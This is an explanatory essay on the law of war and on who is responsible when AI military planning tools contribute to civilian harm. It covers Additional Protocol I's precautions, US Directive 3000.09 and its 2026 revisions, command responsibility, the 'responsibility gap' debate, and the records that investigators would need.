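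The three duties under 2(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so planners have them as well as the commander. A captain who accepts CADET's entry for shelling a building is helping to plan an attack, and cannot leave all the verification to the colonel who signs the plan. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions or larger units, but it later withdrew that reservation.

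Legal duties can vary with a person's job. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, advises care in working out what the law requires of those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. A gun crew that receives only coordinates usually can't check the target, but a scout nearby may be the first to learn that something is wrong. The software has no legal duties. The developer who wrote its general rule about artillery, perhaps years earlier, probably doesn't count as planning this particular attack.

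The Protocol defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, so most of the 500 entries in a large plan are not attacks. But the duty of constant care also covers the other entries, and Article 58 requires armies to avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. CADET's minefield rule sends the guns to the nearest point within range. If that point is a schoolyard, the plan exposes the school to enemy fire, even if the guns' own shells land in an empty field. An officer who checks only the guns' target would miss the risk to the school.

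### Treaty law and customary law

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign.

These three states still have similar duties under customary law, which comes from practices that states generally follow and regard as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an organization that promotes the law of war, published a study of customary rules in 2005. In its online casebook, the ICRC matches Article 57 to rules 15 to 21 of that study.

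The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions when planning attacks but does not accept every rule on the ICRC's list. In a 1991 legal letter, the US Army denied that paragraph 3, on choosing the least dangerous target, was part of customary law. An American and a British brigade using the same planning tool would therefore have mostly the same legal duties, but the British brigade would have a clearer obligation to compare alternative targets.

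### How much checking a software estimate needs

Most of the duties in Article 57 require only what is feasible. When they joined the Protocol, several states defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. For proportionality, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in its 2003 Galić judgment whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A planner can therefore be wrong without breaking the law, but has to make reasonable use of the available information.

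Article 57 doesn't mention computers. Some lawyers argue that it requires a certain analysis, not necessarily by a human, so a machine that verified targets as well as people do could satisfy it. Even on that view, someone needs good reason to believe the machine is that reliable. If tests show that 99% of a tool's entries for buildings are correct, and a plan calls for firing on 40 of them, the chance that at least one of those entries is wrong is still about one in three. The 99% figure is useful for deciding how much to check, but it doesn't verify any particular building.

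The time available also affects which precautions are feasible. The brigade issues its order at 14:00 and the guns fire at 06:00 the next day. Sixteen hours is normally long enough to fly a drone over a doubtful building, so relying on an old map entry alone would be hard to defend. When firing on enemy artillery, the commander may have only seconds to respond, so most precautions must already be in the plan, such as areas around villages that the guns may not fire into without further approval.

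Faster tools may also make the duty more demanding. A staff planning by hand could truthfully say it had no time to work out a second plan that kept the shelling away from the village, but this would be harder to claim with a tool that can replan in 20 seconds.

Proportionality is harder to delegate to software than verification. A program can estimate how many people live within range of a shell burst, but there is no agreed number at which harm becomes "excessive". The Swedish battalion planner's scoring formula has no term for civilians, so two plans with the same military result would get the same score even if one destroyed a village. Developers could add such a term, but they would have to decide long before the battle how many civilian lives count as much as an enemy tank. A commander who approved the top-ranked plan without knowing that weighting would not really have made the judgment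 the law requires.

### Does US policy on autonomous weapons cover planning tools?

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 edition). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces the policy back to November 2012. The directive requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces can use them.

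The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It uses the department's dictionary definition of a weapon system, which is one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. A howitzer can fire without CADET, so a tool that only writes a synchronization matrix for officers to review is outside the directive, even if the matrix schedules all artillery fire.

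Connecting the tool to the guns could make the combined system an autonomous weapon under the directive, whose definition matches the common one. For example, it would be one if radar detected an enemy battery and the software selected it as a target and fired without human approval. If an operator chose the battery and the software only timed the shots, the system would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

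Approving the plan the day before would not necessarily count as choosing the target. The directive lets an operator select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class. An officer who approves "fire on any enemy artillery that opens fire" has approved a class. If a machine later picks the battery and fires, the officer's approval does not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

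CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition under which software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself be a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions. Under the broader definition, CADET's search for enemy guns might need a review, while its fuel schedule would not. Because CADET produces both in one run, officials would have to classify its functions separately.

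Planning tools outside the directive are still subject to the law of war. The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, refer to AI capabilities in general. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel remain responsible for the use of AI, and the "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. However, these principles don't require three senior officials to approve a planning tool, and compliance with them is uneven. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding in October that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

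The directive also doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, although the agency has played an active part in armed drone operations. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the 2026 defense act, requires notice of such waivers. But outsiders know little about how the reviews work, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about them, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

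### What the 2026 orders add

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would protect service members and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

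For planning tools, other parts of the memorandum may matter more than the update. The memorandum covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, including software that isn't a weapon. It calls for all this AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. It also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex. If that policy sets rules for planning tools, those rules could fill much of the gap the weapons directive leaves.

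The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but only for following rules against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. A commander's responsibility for shelling the wrong house abroad comes from the law of war and military law, which the memorandum doesn't change.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would go further by requiring systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to record target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and it was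 uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. The Pentagon had also asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing.

The government and the AI company Anthropic are in dispute over whether a supplier may limit military use. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models, and the June memorandum is meant to stop companies from blocking or degrading AI that forces depend on. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. Herbert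 Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the company's ability to influence its models as a security risk, while a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government has a good argument that a supplier should not be able to switch off a planning tool during a battle. The argument is weaker against limits agreed in advance, because a supplier may know that its model is too unreliable for some lawful uses.

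### The Red Cross, the United Nations and allies

The ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable ones and on those that target people. Its position on AI that supports decisions is milder. It accepts that such tools could give commanders better information and so help protect civilians, but wants them to support human judgment rather than replace it. It also regards the duties in Article 57 as belonging to people, so a commander cannot pass them to a machine.

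In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in a resolution that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. A US-led political declaration from 2023, endorsed by more than 50 states, covers military decision-support software as well as weapons. The endorsing states agree to use documentation that their own personnel can audit, and to train users to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has similar principles, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability.

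None of these commitments is a binding treaty, and none specifies how closely an officer must examine a machine-made plan. The brigade staff's binding duties are still those in Article 57 or its customary equivalent.

### One outdated map entry

Suppose a two-year-old entry in the brigade's map data lists a building beside the road as an enemy ammunition store. The enemy left last winter, and 60 displaced people now live there. The company that supplies the data issued a correction in March, but the brigade's copy dates from January. The planning tool, which stores the age of each entry but doesn't display it, schedules ten minutes of fire on the building. A staff officer checks the target against a map made from the same data, the commander approves the plan, and the shells kill 12 people.

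| | Contribution | What would make the fault more serious |
|---|---|---|
| **Data supplier** | Recorded the store and corrected the entry late | Knew that customers still used the January copy and did not warn them |
| **Developer** | Left the date off the screen | Ignored complaints that users could not spot old entries |
| **Staff officer** | Checked the entry against a map with the same error | Had a recent drone picture and did not look at it |
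| **Commander** | Approved the plan after a 20-minute review | Refused the staff's request for a drone flight |
| **State** | Bought the system and trained the staff | Had no procedure for updating map data |

All five have causal responsibility, because any of them could have prevented the deaths by acting differently. The software does too, as a faulty brake would, but causal responsibility doesn't imply blame.

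Moral responsibility depends on what people knew or should have found out, and on whether they were free to act on it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorized fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the company commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". Others might blame Ramos very little, since every source agreed, but Ramos clearly had to answer for the decision. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the sources, and objects only to letting a machine make the decision.

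Criminal responsibility requires more. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack on them is intentional. A staff officer who honestly believed that the building held ammunition would normally lack that intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal, applying the Protocol's term "wilfully", also accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who saw children in a drone picture and let the attack proceed could therefore be convicted. One who carelessly failed to open the picture would more likely face military discipline.

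A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, as does a 1907 Hague convention that binds the United States. If the staff had done everything feasible, the state might have broken no rule and so owe no compensation, though it could still choose to pay the families.

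Much the same happened in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, but US intelligence officers got its location wrong, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to pursue senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. The Central Intelligence Agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims.

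Developers may be harder to hold legally responsible. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. A family suing the maker of a planning tool in an American court would face the same obstacle.

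### What command responsibility requires

In everyday military language, commanders are responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. That can justify removing a colonel from command after a disaster that no court would treat as a crime. In international criminal law, "command responsibility" is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of a subordinate's crime if:

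1. forces under the commander's effective control committed the crime;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation; and
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The doctrine fits the map example poorly. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and an honest mistake by the staff officer isn't one. The software can't commit a crime either, because it cannot form criminal intent. But a commander can also be directly guilty. A colonel who knows that the building is a shelter and approves the fire anyway has ordered an unlawful attack, even if a program wrote the entry.

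If three earlier plans had caused shelters to be shelled because the data was old, a commander who approved a fourth without fixing the problem could no longer claim to be surprised by the result. Whether that was recklessness or only serious negligence would depend on what the commander had read and been told. When an army passes reports of software faults to its commanders, they have a chance to prevent the next mistake and less excuse if it happens.

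### The "responsibility gap"

Some philosophers argue that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias made the argument about machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behavior through experience, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict.
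3. Therefore, neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible for some of what it does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons in 2007:

1. People may fight a war justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. A fully autonomous weapon makes its own choice of targets.
3. The programmers are not responsible for a choice they could not predict or control, especially if they warned of the risk.
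4. The commander is not responsible either, because the order to use the weapon did not determine the choice.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Therefore, using such weapons is unethical.

Critics mostly attack the claim about commanders. One reply is that someone who releases a dog known to bite is responsible for the bite, even without knowing whom it will attack. A commander who uses an unpredictable weapon among civilians is likewise responsible for choosing to take that risk. If superiors ordered its use and concealed its faults, they are more responsible than the commander. This reply is consistent with the ethical principles in the Department of Defense directive, under which personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

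Several premises don't apply well to a tool whose output a person approves:

| Premise | Does it fit an approved plan? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the machine's choice | Partly. A language model's next plan may be unpredictable, but the finished plan is there to read before anyone acts |
| Nobody can control the choice | Only if the reviewers cannot understand, change or reject the plan in the time they have |
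| The makers are not responsible | Partly. They may not foresee a particular entry, but they can test for common faults |
| The machine cannot be responsible | Yes |
| Someone must be justly answerable for deaths | Yes, as much as for a plan written by hand |

The second row is decisive because a weapon that chooses a target in flight may leave nobody a chance to object, whereas a plan normally stays on a screen for minutes or hours. If the reviewers had only 2.4 seconds per entry, they may have lacked real control, but someone decided how much time to give them. That decision was predictable and under human control, so responsibility shifts to whoever made it rather than disappearing.

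This reply shows that people can be answerable, but it doesn't guarantee that armies will blame the right ones. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A captain who initialed 500 entries is an obvious candidate. Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that nobody seems seriously at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the map example, each person made a small, understandable mistake, and 12 people died. This problem existed long before computers, and it seems more relevant to planning tools than the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. The state's duty to compensate partly addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on finding one person who deserves most of the blame.

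### Records that make an inquiry possible

Investigators can only sort out these contributions if the software and the staff kept records. For the shelling of the shelter, they would need six kinds:

| Record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | The age of the map entry, and whether the March correction ever arrived |
| **Software version** | Whether the developer had already fixed the missing date in a newer version |
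| **Options shown** | Whether the staff saw a plan that left the building alone |
| **Warnings** | Whether the tool flagged the entry, and how many other warnings appeared with it |
| **Edits** | Whether a person added or extended the fire |
| **Approvals** | Who approved the entry, when, and after how long |

An ignored warning should be judged alongside the tool's other warnings. Ignoring it looks reckless if the tool flagged only the building, but if it also flagged 200 harmless entries, the main fault may lie with the design. Approval times are also limited as evidence. A record that all 500 entries were approved in 14 seconds shows that the officer didn't read them, but a record that one entry was open for 30 seconds doesn't prove that the officer read it.

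Language models require more extensive records because the same request can produce different plans. Investigators would need the full prompt, any data the model retrieved, its settings and every version of the plan it returned. They may also want to rerun the same model, perhaps 100 times, to see how often its plans target the shelter, which is possible only if the army or the supplier has kept that model. A contract that lets the supplier replace models every few months should therefore require the supplier to keep the old ones.

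Keeping records carries risks. A complete log contains the approved plan and all the rejected ones, so an enemy who stole it would learn a great deal. Investigators who know which entry was wrong may also judge the reviewers too harshly, because the reviewers saw it among 499 others. And if every report can lead to punishment, officers may stop reporting near misses. Suppose another brigade notices the same outdated building entry an hour before its order is due and deletes it. Nobody is hurt, but a prompt report could save the people in the shelter. Air forces address this problem by separating safety investigations, which look for causes, from disciplinary ones, and armies could do the same for planning software.

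### The dispute over AI in the Iran war

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge responsibility without such records. According to Lacey, US forces used AI-assisted targeting in the campaign. A deadly strike on a school in the city of Minab became part of the debate about these tools. Oliverio reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

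The use of AI in the campaign does not establish what it contributed to the strike on the school. There are at least three possibilities, and each raises different questions:

- If software nominated the building, investigators would ask what data it used, how reliable it was, and what the reviewers checked.
- If people chose the building and software only organized the target list, the error came from human intelligence work, though the speed of the process may have left less time to find it.
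- If software had no part in the strike, the case is evidence about military targeting in general and not about AI.

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot is compatible with all three possibilities. It is also compatible with the witnesses' warning, because a person can make the final decision using a file that contains errors. For the same reason, the deaths alone do not prove that a machine chose the target or that a person committed a crime.

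The case also concerns targeting, which is only part of planning. Investigators of a strike ask mainly whether the building was a lawful target and whether the attackers took feasible precautions. A brigade's plan can harm civilians without any wrong target, for example by sending a convoy through a crowded street or by destroying the only bridge to a hospital. The bridge may be a lawful target, and every log entry about it may be accurate. Investigators would then need to find out whether anyone had considered the hospital, which they could not learn from a log of target selections alone.
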